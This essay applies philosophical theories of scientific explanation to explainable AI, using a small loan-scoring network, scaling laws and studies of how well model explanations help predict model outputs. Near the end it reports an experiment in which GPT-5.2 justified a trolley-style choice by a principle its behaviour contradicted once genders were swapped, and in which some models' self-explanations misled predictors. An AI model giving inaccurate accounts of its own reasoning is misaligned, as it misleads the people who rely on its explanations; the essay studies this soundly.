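# Theories of Scientific Explanation as Standards for Explainable AI

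## What is there to explain in a neural network, and what are the rival accounts of explanation?

A theory of scientific explanation is an account of what makes a set of statements an explanation of something rather than a description or a prediction of it. The modern debate starts with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who argued in 1948 that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature. Other philosophers found counterexamples and built rival theories on statistics, causes, unification or the interests of the person asking. According to *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper on automated scientific discovery, there is still no consensus on a single account.

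In this debate, the explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, and the explanans is whatever explains it. Most theorists consider only explanations of why something happens, not of what a word means or how to bake a pie. They also agree that a statement can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can accurately describe a species' plumage without explaining why the species has it.

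Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, trace it back to early expert systems such as MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antimicrobial therapy. MYCIN used explicit rules, so a doctor could ask for the reasoning behind its advice. Neural networks contain no such list of rules, so many XAI researchers apply a separate method to a network after training, which yields a post-hoc explanation. One such method highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to its classification, and another fits a simple model that approximates the network near a single input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead explain a network by its internal features and the computations that connect them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical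 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a side in the philosophers' dispute about explanation when they define this younger field by the explanations it seeks. These explanations concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to real parts of the network, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be wrong.

### A network with two inputs

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, is an input to the next layer. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The layers between the input and the output are called hidden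 layers.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a very small network. The inputs are income x1 and debt x2, both between 0 and 10 in units of 10,000 euros. The output is a score s, and the bank approves the loan if s is at least 2. Here are two networks that could do the job:

Network A: s = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

Network B: s = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 10) − 10

Network A has two hidden units. The surplus unit, ReLU(x1 − x2), measures how far income exceeds debt, and the shortfall unit, ReLU(x2 − x1), measures how far debt exceeds income. Network B has a single hidden unit with a bias of 10, which its output unit subtracts. The table shows both networks' computations for three applicants.

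| Income | Debt | A: surplus unit | A: shortfall unit | B: hidden unit | Score in both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 | refusal |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 17 | 7 | approval |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −4 | refusal |

Both networks compute s = x1 − x2 for every applicant in the range, not only for these three. In network A, if income is at least as large as debt, the shortfall unit is zero and the surplus unit equals x1 − x2. If debt is larger, the surplus unit is zero and the output is −(x2 − x1), which is again x1 − x2. In network B, income is never below 0 and debt never above 10, so x1 − x2 + 10 is never negative. ReLU therefore leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 10 gives x1 − x2. Outside the range, the networks can differ. An applicant with no income and a debt of 12 would score −12 in A and −10 in B. The applicant in the first row, with an income of 50,000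 euros and a debt of 40,000, scores 1 in both networks, and the bank refuses the loan.

Engineers normally specify a procedure that produces a network's weights, rather than writing the weights by hand. In supervised learning, the dominant method, they collect examples labeled with the correct output, start the network with arbitrary weights, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to calculate whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce the error. The algorithm makes those changes and repeats the process many times.

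Researchers can read off every weight in a trained network, so it is not obvious that anything is left to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the paradox of the field that researchers know a network's arithmetic completely but typically do not know how it performs its task. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, attribute the difficulty to the interactions between the many units, which are too complex for anyone to match the units' activity easily with features that people recognize in the data. They also discuss a deflationary view from Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, that existing accounts of explanation already cover the outputs of deep networks. On this view, one can explain an output by citing the network as a web of causes, even though the explanation is hard to understand. Beisbart and Räz object that computer scientists do not have a finished explanation that merely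 needs interpreting. The dispute is hard to settle without knowing what the explanation is meant to explain, and "why did the network do that?" can mean at least four things.

### Four explananda

Someone may want to know why the network gave one particular output. The refused applicant, for example, wants to know why their score was 1, which meant a refusal. This question is local under the usual distinction in XAI, which Mattioli and colleagues describe. A method is local if it explains a single prediction and global if it explains the whole model.

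A regulator might instead ask why the bank approves exactly those applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20,000 euros. This explanandum is global because it concerns the whole input-output function, and it is the same for networks A and B because they compute the same function.

The two networks differ in their internal computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. A description of network A as adding 10 to the difference and then subtracting it would get every score right but every intermediate value wrong. Questions about internals can be local or global, and a local answer may leave out a lot. The shortfall unit in network A has the value 0 for the refused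 applicant, so tracing this one refusal doesn't show what the unit is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single correct internal explanation, while *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues for caution about assuming so.

Finally, one may ask why training produced this function, or these weights, which is a global question about the network's history. Wesley Salmon, whose causal account of explanation appears below, distinguished the etiological side of an explanation, which traces how something came about, from the constitutive side, which describes the inner workings that make it what it is. Training belongs to the etiological side, and the internal computation belongs to the constitutive side. The loan example shows that facts about training can leave the internal computation unexplained. If every training example carries the label x1 − x2, both A and B fit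 all of them without error, so the examples cannot explain why training produced one network rather than the other. An explanation would have to cite something else, such as the number of hidden units the engineers allowed or the initial weights.

For large networks, the question about training is usually why they generalize, that is, why they do well on inputs outside the training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomized data may memorize it without ever generalizing, so structure in the data must be part of the answer. Beisbart and Räz summarize a more specific answer, proposed by Tishby and Zaslavsky in 2015, that training balances accurate prediction with a compressed representation of the input. Räz has since connected that proposal with Salmon's statistical theory of explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper,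 lists developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, among the lines of work that might supply lawlike principles.

All four explananda concern the model. A different project uses a model to explain the world, and the two are easy to confuse because they use the same methods. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls the first "model audit" and the second "scientific inference". An auditor is skeptical of the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while an investigator doing scientific inference trusts the model, after enough auditing, and treats its properties as evidence about the phenomenon. From a complete explanation of the loan network, an auditor could learn why the bank refused the applicant, but an economist could not learn whether people with a surplus of 10,000 euros tend to default. Success at one task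 also does not require success at the other. Beisbart and Räz report an argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan that a poorly understood network for detecting melanoma can still improve doctors' understanding of melanoma, provided there is good evidence connecting the model to the disease. XAI needs a standard for the auditor's task of explaining the model.

### Six accounts of explanation

Hempel's covering-law account treats explanation as derivation. In its deductive-nomological form ("nomological" means, roughly, lawful), the phenomenon being explained follows logically from at least one law and some particular conditions. *Theories of Explanation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: any infant whose cells have three copies of chromosome 21 has Down's syndrome, this infant's cells have three copies, so this infant has Down's syndrome. In the inductive-statistical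 form, the law only makes the phenomenon highly probable.

In Salmon's statistical-relevance account of 1971, an explanation lists the factors that change the probability of an outcome and gives that probability for each group defined by those factors. It does not have to derive the outcome or make it highly probable. Penicillin belongs in the explanation of a quick recovery from a strep infection if patients with a non-resistant strain recover quickly more often with it than without it, even if quick recovery remains unlikely.

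Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed the unificationist account, on which scientists explain by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Newton's law of gravitation is the standard example, because it uses one pattern to explain how planets move and how objects fall on Earth.

Salmon later gave up on purely statistical explanation and proposed the causal-mechanical account. In this account, to explain an event is to trace the physical processes and interactions that led to it or make it up, such as the paths and collision of two billiard balls. Philosophers known as the new mechanists extended the idea to biology, where they explain a phenomenon by describing the organized parts and activities that produce it.

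James Woodward's interventionist account also concerns causes, but it requires a different kind of information about them. An explanation has to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by showing how the explanandum would change if someone intervened on other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* makes clear that this requires a relationship that holds under at least some interventions, but that the relationship need not be a law of nature.

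In the pragmatic account of Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, an explanation is an answer to a question, and the context determines which question. According to van Fraassen, someone who asks why something happened is always asking why it happened rather than some alternative, which they may leave unstated. The context also determines what kind of information counts as relevant.

The table applies each account to the refusal. It follows the pattern of *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022), a survey for AI researchers that sorts the accounts by what the explanans contains and how it relates to the explanandum. The percentages assume that applicants are spread evenly over the whole range of incomes and debts. On a square with sides of 10, applicants with a surplus of at least 2 fill a triangle with two sides of 8, which is 32% of the area.

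| Account | What it requires | An explanation of the refusal that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Covering-law | True premises, including a law, that entail the explanandum or make it highly probable | The bank refuses every score below 2, the score is income minus debt, and 5 − 4 = 1. |
| Statistical-relevance | The factors that change the outcome's probability, with the probability in each group | The bank refuses 68% of all applicants, 100% of those with a surplus below 2, like this one, and 0% of the others. |
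| Unificationist | A derivation whose pattern belongs to the smallest set that covers the most facts | "Subtract debt from income and compare with 2" yields this refusal and every other decision. |
| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes, or the organized parts and activities, that produce the explanandum | In network A the surplus unit had the value 1 and the shortfall unit 0, so the output was 1, which is short of 2. |
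| Interventionist | How the explanandum would change under interventions on other variables | With an income of 6 or a debt of 3, the score would have been 2 and the bank would have approved. |
| Pragmatic | A relevant answer to the question asked, given its context and contrast | Why this applicant rather than a neighbor with the same income and a debt of 2? This applicant owes more. |

Every entry in the right-hand column is true of network A, but the accounts differ on which of these facts explain the refusal and whether they do so on their own. Only the causal-mechanical entry would be false of network B. The list could also include functional explanations, as the survey in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) does. *From Observation to Insight* treats the main accounts as complementary. That view is easy to accept in the loan example, where each account supplies a reasonable sentence,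 but harder in the cases philosophers have collected for decades, where an explanation satisfies one account but not another.

### Three tests

The best-known test case concerns asymmetry. The laws of optics and geometry let us derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's elevation. A 10-meter pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 meters when the sun is at 30 degrees. The same laws let us derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's elevation. Valentino and Freitas write out both arguments, which differ only in that the conclusion and one premise have swapped places. Yet the pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the other way around. The loan network allows the same reversal. We can derive an income of 5 (50,000 euros) from a score of 1 and a debt of 4, but the score does not explain why the applicant earns that much.

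Hempel replied that examples of this kind show only that some explanations have no practical use, and that usefulness is not a matter for philosophical analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply cogent, but adds that almost everyone who tried to improve on his theory accepted the objection as legitimate. Van Fraassen partly agrees with Hempel, because he treats the asymmetry as a matter of context. The test is therefore not neutral, and an account that fails it has a possible, though unpopular, defense.

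Henry Kyburg supplied the example for irrelevance in 1965. A witch hexes a sample of table salt by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water; this sample is hexed and in water; so it dissolves. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the hex is irrelevant because ordinary salt dissolves too. Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". "The bank refuses everyone who applies on a Tuesday with a score below 2" also includes an irrelevant condition. Here the irrelevance is obvious, because the network has two inputs and the day of the week is not one of them. It would be much less obvious in a network with millions of units, where a researcher may have no independent idea of which ones matter.

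Factivity is the requirement that the statements in an explanation be true. Hempel and Oppenheim imposed it on the explanans from the start, and called an argument that merely has the right form a "potential explanation". Many but not all later accounts keep some version of the requirement. Networks A and B show why it matters for AI. Someone might explain network A by saying that it adds 10 to the surplus and then subtracts it. This statement predicts every decision network A makes, but it is false, and comparing outputs within the range would never expose the error.

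For large networks, factivity seems to lead to a dilemma, which Beisbart and Räz develop from an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin holds that a completely correct explanation would duplicate the model, so any explanation simple enough to use must be wrong somewhere. The loan network shows that an explanation can leave out detail without being wrong. "The score is income minus debt" is much simpler than network A and mentions neither of its hidden units, yet it is exactly true over the whole range of applicants. But the argument still works if nobody has a short true statement of this kind for the networks that people most want explained. Beisbart and Räz thought in 2022 that this was the situation for deep networks. They suggested continuing to require that explanations be true, waiting for such explanations if necessary, and letting a more modest kind of understanding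 rest on simplified models in the meantime.

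## Can a network's output be explained by deriving it from laws?

In Hempel's deductive-nomological schema, the explanandum, or statement of what is to be explained, follows deductively from true premises that state laws and particular facts. At least one of the premises must be a law without which the argument would be invalid.

The answer therefore depends largely on what counts as a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats two of Hempel's examples. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, and it helps explain why a particular sample expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" might be equally true, but it doesn't explain why any member is bald. Hempel required laws to have a general form that does not refer to particular things. He never found a full definition, though, and no later one has won general acceptance.

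Hempel thought that such an argument explains an event because it shows that, given the laws and the circumstances, the event was to be expected. For the same reason, he held that an explanation could have served as a prediction. His inductive-statistical schema extends the idea to laws of the form "the probability of P, given Q, is r", where r must be high. If only 20% of treated patients recover quickly, the schema provides no explanation of a quick recovery. Hempel also recognized deductive-statistical explanation, which deduces a narrow statistical regularity from a broader one.

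### Four arguments about one applicant

The table shows three ways to derive the loan applicant's refusal and one way to derive their income.

| Argument | General premise | Particular facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the weights of network A | Every hidden unit outputs ReLU of its weighted inputs, the score is the weighted sum of those outputs, and the bank refuses every score below 2. | The surplus unit has input weights 1 and −1 and output weight 1. The shortfall unit has input weights −1 and 1 and output weight −1. Income is 5 and debt is 4. | The bank refuses the loan. |
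| From the rule | The bank refuses everyone whose income minus debt is below 2. | Income is 5 and debt is 4. | The bank refuses the loan. |
| In reverse | The score is always income minus debt. | The score is 1 and debt is 4. | Income is 5. |
| With a postcode | The bank refuses everyone whose postcode starts with 7 and whose income minus debt is below 2. | The postcode starts with 7, income is 5 and debt is 4. | The bank refuses the loan. |

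If we allow the general premises to count as laws, all four arguments satisfy Hempel's conditions. The reverse argument has the same fault as deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow. The postcode argument has the same fault as the hexed salt example. Hempel's condition that the argument must need a law doesn't rule it out, because the argument does need its general premise, since nothing else connects the applicant with a refusal. But Hempel did not require every clause in that premise to be relevant to the refusal, and the clause about postcodes is irrelevant.

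Unificationists add a condition that excludes the two bad arguments and keep the rest of the account. One could instead conclude that derivation was never what made an explanation explanatory. Either way, a valid derivation from true general premises is not sufficient for an explanation, which matters for the claim that researchers already have explanations of neural networks.

### Weights as premises

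Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, claim that a network's output can be explained by deriving it from laws. Their example is a ResNet-18 network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. They would explain one classification by deducing it from all the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to its most probable class.

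This list would be enormous, but they argue that its size is irrelevant. If a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when we replace the law with a hundred laws that jointly entail it. They make similar arguments for inductive-statistical, causal-mechanical and new mechanist explanations, and conclude that adding complexity makes a phenomenon harder to understand but never less explainable. Yunus Prasetya has replied that this conclusion fails on the unificationist account, where complexity counts against an explanation.

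Páez rejects the whole argument in *Axe the X in XAI*. His most direct objection is that a list of weights contains no law. Hempel wrote that a statement equivalent to a finite conjunction of singular sentences is not a law, and "this weight is 1, that weight is −1" is such a conjunction.

Páez is right about the list, but other premises are available. Erasmus and colleagues also discuss a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, where the general premise is the function h(x) = |x| and the inputs are the particular facts. "For every income and debt, network A's score is ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)" is general in the same way. It covers applicants the bank has never seen, so it isn't one of the "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data" that Hempel wanted to exclude. It does refer to a particular thing, network A, but the weights argument in the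 table avoids this by listing the weights among the particular facts, which leaves a general premise about how hidden units work.

It is harder to say whether that premise is a law. Engineers chose it, and if a chip computed something else, they would call the chip faulty rather than give up the premise. But the special sciences have a similar problem. Mendel's law of segregation has exceptions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers call such generalizations laws while others say they explain without being laws. Someone who takes the second view rejects Hempel's schema but can still accept the derivation as an explanation.

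Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights. The hidden layers cannot be accessed directly, he writes, and many different settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well. So nobody can know which setting produced the output or show that an explanation citing a particular setting is true.

This objection fails wherever the weights can be inspected. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and activation. The problem Páez cites, which statisticians call non-identifiability, arises when the data do not determine the weights. Networks A and B give the same scores to every applicant in the range, so nobody could tell from the bank's decisions which one it uses, but anyone who opens the file can see. The objection does apply to people without access, such as the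 applicant or a regulator who can only submit test cases. This limits who can check the explanation, and the bank could remove that limit by publishing the weights.

Páez also objects that there can be no deterministic law linking inputs and outputs, because no class of inputs will inevitably produce the correct decision every time. But the explanandum is the output, whether or not it is correct. A network that wrongly labels the same mammogram "dense" every time is still deterministic. Páez himself relies on networks being deterministic when he discusses statistical explanation, saying that a trained network does not behave stochastically.

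His claim that the derivation reveals little is stronger. In a nonlinear network, the effect of changing one input depends on the others, so a list of weights doesn't show how the inputs relate to the output. Erasmus and colleagues would answer that this is a failure of understanding, not of explanation. They also say that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way that a hex is. But some of the detail in the loan network does seem irrelevant. The shortfall unit outputs 0 for this applicant, and if we change its weights from −1 and 1 to −1 and 1.2, its weighted sum is −0.2 and it still outputs 0. Any weights that keep the unit inactive would give the same result. A complete list of a large network's weights could contain many such irrelevant details, and Hempel's schema provides no way to identify them.

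Páez sums up his case as a dilemma. If an "explanation" is whatever produces the output, known or unknown, then every output trivially has one. If it is a true text that someone can always provide, then the claim that networks are explainable is false. The second half of the dilemma is much weaker for networks with open weights, because someone can provide the text. What remains of the thesis is the fairly modest claim that if a short derivation explains an output, a long one can too. This doesn't establish that the short derivation explains the output, and the reverse and postcode arguments give us reason to doubt that it does. Páez concludes that XAI should aim at understanding instead.

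One can also ask why the network behaves as it does in general. Páez argues that Hempel's model covers only particular events, so it would leave a whole network unexplained. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel and Oppenheim meant the model to cover regularities too, such as the law of refraction. "The score is income minus debt" is such a regularity, and it can be deduced from either network's weights over the range of applicants. In 1948, however, Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not solve the special problems of explaining laws.

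The inductive-statistical schema is worse at explaining single outputs. Suppose the mammogram network agrees with experts on 94% of dense tissue, and an expert has judged this image dense. The network will then very probably call it dense. As Páez says, this only repeats that the network is reliable and leaves out how it reached the classification. The schema also provides no explanation for the other 6%, which are the classifications a doctor would most want explained. Erasmus and colleagues instead use the schema to explain the network's accuracy, and they take the statistical laws from the training procedure. Páez objects that they don't say what these laws are.

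### Scaling laws

Researchers have found regularities that could fill this gap. The best known concern a network's loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers. A scaling law relates the loss on test data to the resources used in training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

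Here N is the number of parameters (weights and biases), D is the amount of training data, and e is the irreducible loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate the other constants from smaller training runs. In simpler versions, the loss is proportional to a power of the total computation. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reports exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 across tasks in vision, language and audio. With these exponents, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by 15% to 55%.

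Researchers can derive the approximate loss of a finished network from a scaling law and the size of the training run. This resembles Hempel's deductive-statistical explanation, because the conclusion is about an average. The quality of the explanation depends on how far the law holds beyond the runs researchers used to fit it.

Scaling laws seem to hold for a moderate distance beyond the models they were fitted to. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to small models extrapolated well across one order of magnitude. Further out, independent fits to different samples gave increasingly different predictions, although each fit used 128 runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. At large scales the predicted loss approaches the irreducible loss, and estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that changing the data or the training method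 can alter the curve itself, which is a different problem from uncertainty about the path of a fixed curve.

The accuracy of a prediction also depends on which law is used. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) compared two laws on models with varied architectures and used them to predict the loss of models with a billion parameters. Hoffmann's law was off by 11.8% to 13.4%, while the paper's own revised law was off by less than 0.72%. Both laws were less accurate for models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size.

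Scaling laws work best for predicting loss. People usually care more about whether a model can do a particular task, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, performance on such tasks does not follow a predictable law. Some tasks improved suddenly, some showed no trend, and others got worse before they got better. The paper reuses data from two earlier projects and acknowledges that better measurement might reveal more regularity. But it also found that a law that holds in one setup can fail in another, which is a serious defect in a candidate law.

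Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly distinguish the claim that loss follows a power law, which is falsifiable because the curve could flatten, from the claim that new abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls, which is unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. For the same reason, the second claim cannot serve as a premise in Hempel's schema. For example, "larger models gain new abilities" does not entail that a model of a certain size can do arithmetic.

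Even where a scaling law holds, nobody is sure why. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) derived exponents from the number of dimensions along which the data effectively vary, and found that switching datasets or adding noise strongly changed the exponent. Many researchers have suspected that scaling laws come from power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested this by training language-model architectures to predict random walks, which are sequences of random steps between connected points. Scaling laws appeared even when the data contained no power-law correlations. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

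The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* contrasts laws with regularities that scientists think need explaining, such as the ocean tides. Scaling laws currently look more like regularities of this kind. They could still serve as premises in an explanation, since *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (2024) argues that some laws that describe phenomena are explanatory and others are not. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a fitted power law summarizes a regime and does not by itself identify the mechanism.

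A scaling law also doesn't explain why the applicant was refused a loan. It predicts test loss, which is an average over many cases, and two networks with the same loss can score any one of them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar debate about whether quantum mechanics explains an individual atom's decay or only the probability that it decays. There may be nothing more to find out about the individual decay, but there is more to find out about the loan decision, because the network's weights and input determine the score.

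### Regularities in training and across models

Some regularities of training have a stronger claim to be laws because researchers can partly derive them. One concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction of weight change where it curves most. In experiments that Simon and colleagues describe, researchers trained three architectures on a standard image dataset, using the whole training set for every step. Sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. It then stayed near that value, which researchers call the edge of stability.

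An example with one weight shows where the threshold 2/η comes from, where η is the learning rate. Suppose the loss is ½λθ², where θ is the weight and λ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is less than 2/η, this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so θ moves toward the minimum at 0. If λ is greater, θ overshoots by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a multiplier of −0.9, and a curvature of 21 gives −1.1. In real networks the loss isn't an exact parabola, and later work explains how the growing oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions. Researchers still can't explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

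Other laws apply to individual units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the function the network computes. Simon and colleagues explain that symmetries like this one keep certain quantities constant during training, provided the steps are infinitely small. For a single ReLU unit, the constant quantity is the sum of the squares of its input weights and bias, minus the square of its output weight. It equals 1 for each hidden unit in network A, and 1 + 1 + 100 − 1 = 101 for the one in network B.

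If the engineers start with weights and biases between −1 and 1, the quantity is at most 3, so training can't end with network B's weights. This is a covering-law explanation of a fact about one network's history, using a law that researchers can derive. It is approximate because real training takes finite steps. Scaling B's input weights and bias down to about 0.32, −0.32 and 3.2, and its output weight up to about 3.2, reduces the quantity to about 0.2 without changing any score. The law therefore explains why training did not produce B's exact weights, but not why it produced A's method of computing the score rather than B's.

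Some regularities also hold across models. Networks with different architectures often represent their inputs in similar ways, even when one is trained on images and another on text, and the similarity increases with size and performance. Simon and colleagues say that the full extent of this convergence is unknown and depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

Most of these regularities concern averages or overall structure, but one concerns single outputs. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and models with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise. We can therefore use one model's image to predict roughly what another will produce. We could put this prediction into Hempel's form, with the agreement between models as the law. But the first model's image doesn't produce the second's, just as a shadow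 doesn't produce a flagpole, and the derivation leaves out whatever in the data or training leads both models to nearly the same image.

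## If people can predict a model, has it been explained?

An image from one diffusion model can predict another model's image without explaining it. Such cases are awkward for Hempel, who thought that explanations and predictions were the same kind of argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav Hempel (1905—1997)*, he saw only a pragmatic difference between them. Someone who explains an event already takes it to have happened, while someone who predicts it is trying to show that it will. Philosophers call this view the symmetry thesis. It implies that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) made this a condition of adequacy. It also implies that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation once the event has happened.

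The barometer is the standard example of prediction without explanation. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, anyone who runs loan network B on an applicant can predict network A's decision with certainty, but B's output doesn't explain A's, because both depend on the applicant's income and debt.

Paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain, is a counterexample to the claim that whatever explains an event could also have been used to predict it. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, so the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a patient's syphilis explains their paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the infection would have predicted that the patient wouldn't either.

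Hempel discussed both kinds of example in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He denied that syphilis alone explains paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won a lottery, even though only people who buy tickets can win. He was less sure that predictions are always potential explanations. Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles, but they don't seem to explain the fever that follows. Hempel suggested that there may be no strict law linking the spots to the disease, since a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots alone. The same defense works for the barometer, because someone can push the needle down without causing a storm. It works less well for the loan networks, whose decisions always agree as a matter of arithmetic.

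### Prediction as a test

The symmetry thesis matters for XAI because researchers often test explanations by prediction. Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring it on practical grounds, because the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown and nobody can check an explanation against them directly. But a researcher who accepts an explanation because it helps people predict the model still needs a reply to the barometer example.

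The test has two common versions. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an explanation and an input, and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts what the model would do if the input were changed. For example, someone might learn that the bank refused an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 because the debt was too close to the income, and then have to predict the decision if the debt were 3. Some philosophers treat the ability to answer such what-if questions as a mark of understanding.

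Counterfactual simulation can identify some explanations that, like a barometer reading, predict an outcome without giving its cause. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants because of heavy debts, and applicants whose postcode starts with 7 usually have heavy debts. "The bank refuses people from that area" would then predict many decisions about actual applicants. But it would wrongly predict that an applicant could change the decision by moving house with the same income and debt. Counterfactual simulation is therefore a stricter test than prediction in Hempel's sense, provided that it includes the right changes.

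Both versions need a baseline, which is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation. The bank refuses 68% of applicants, for example, so someone who always guesses "refusal" is right 68% of the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract the baseline and divide by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

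If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, which closes 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. A rise from 90% to 93% also closes 30% of the gap. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate.

A false explanation can have a positive score. Suppose the person who always guesses "refusal" hears that the bank refuses people whose debt exceeds their income, although the bank has no such rule. They will now be wrong only about the 18% of applicants with a surplus between 0 and 2. Their accuracy rises from 68% to 82%, which closes about 44% of the gap to 100%.

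In the best-known early experiments, people tried to predict the model's outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran forward and counterfactual tests of five explanation methods on text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, helped with tabular data, and a method based on similar examples helped in counterfactual tests. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

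Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict a model's estimates of New York apartment prices. People predicted best when the model used only two features and they could see how it worked. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Someone can therefore predict a model well and still be bad at judging when to trust it.

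### Models that explain themselves

Human experiments are expensive, so many recent studies use language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer two-choice questions and explain their answers. Most questions described a person by a short list of features, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. They paired 7,000 questions with similar ones from the same datasets, usually differing in at most two features. Five language models then predicted the original model's answer to the second question in each pair, with and without its explanation for the first.

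Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. The benefit varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car hit four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it made the car swerve. A counterfactual test like this can show that a stated reason is wrong without anyone looking inside the model.

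Mayne and colleagues also argue that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations closed 30% to 36% of the gap, and the substitutes closed 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to what happened inside the original model. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from information that another model could infer from the question and the answer, such as which symptoms usually suggest heart disease.

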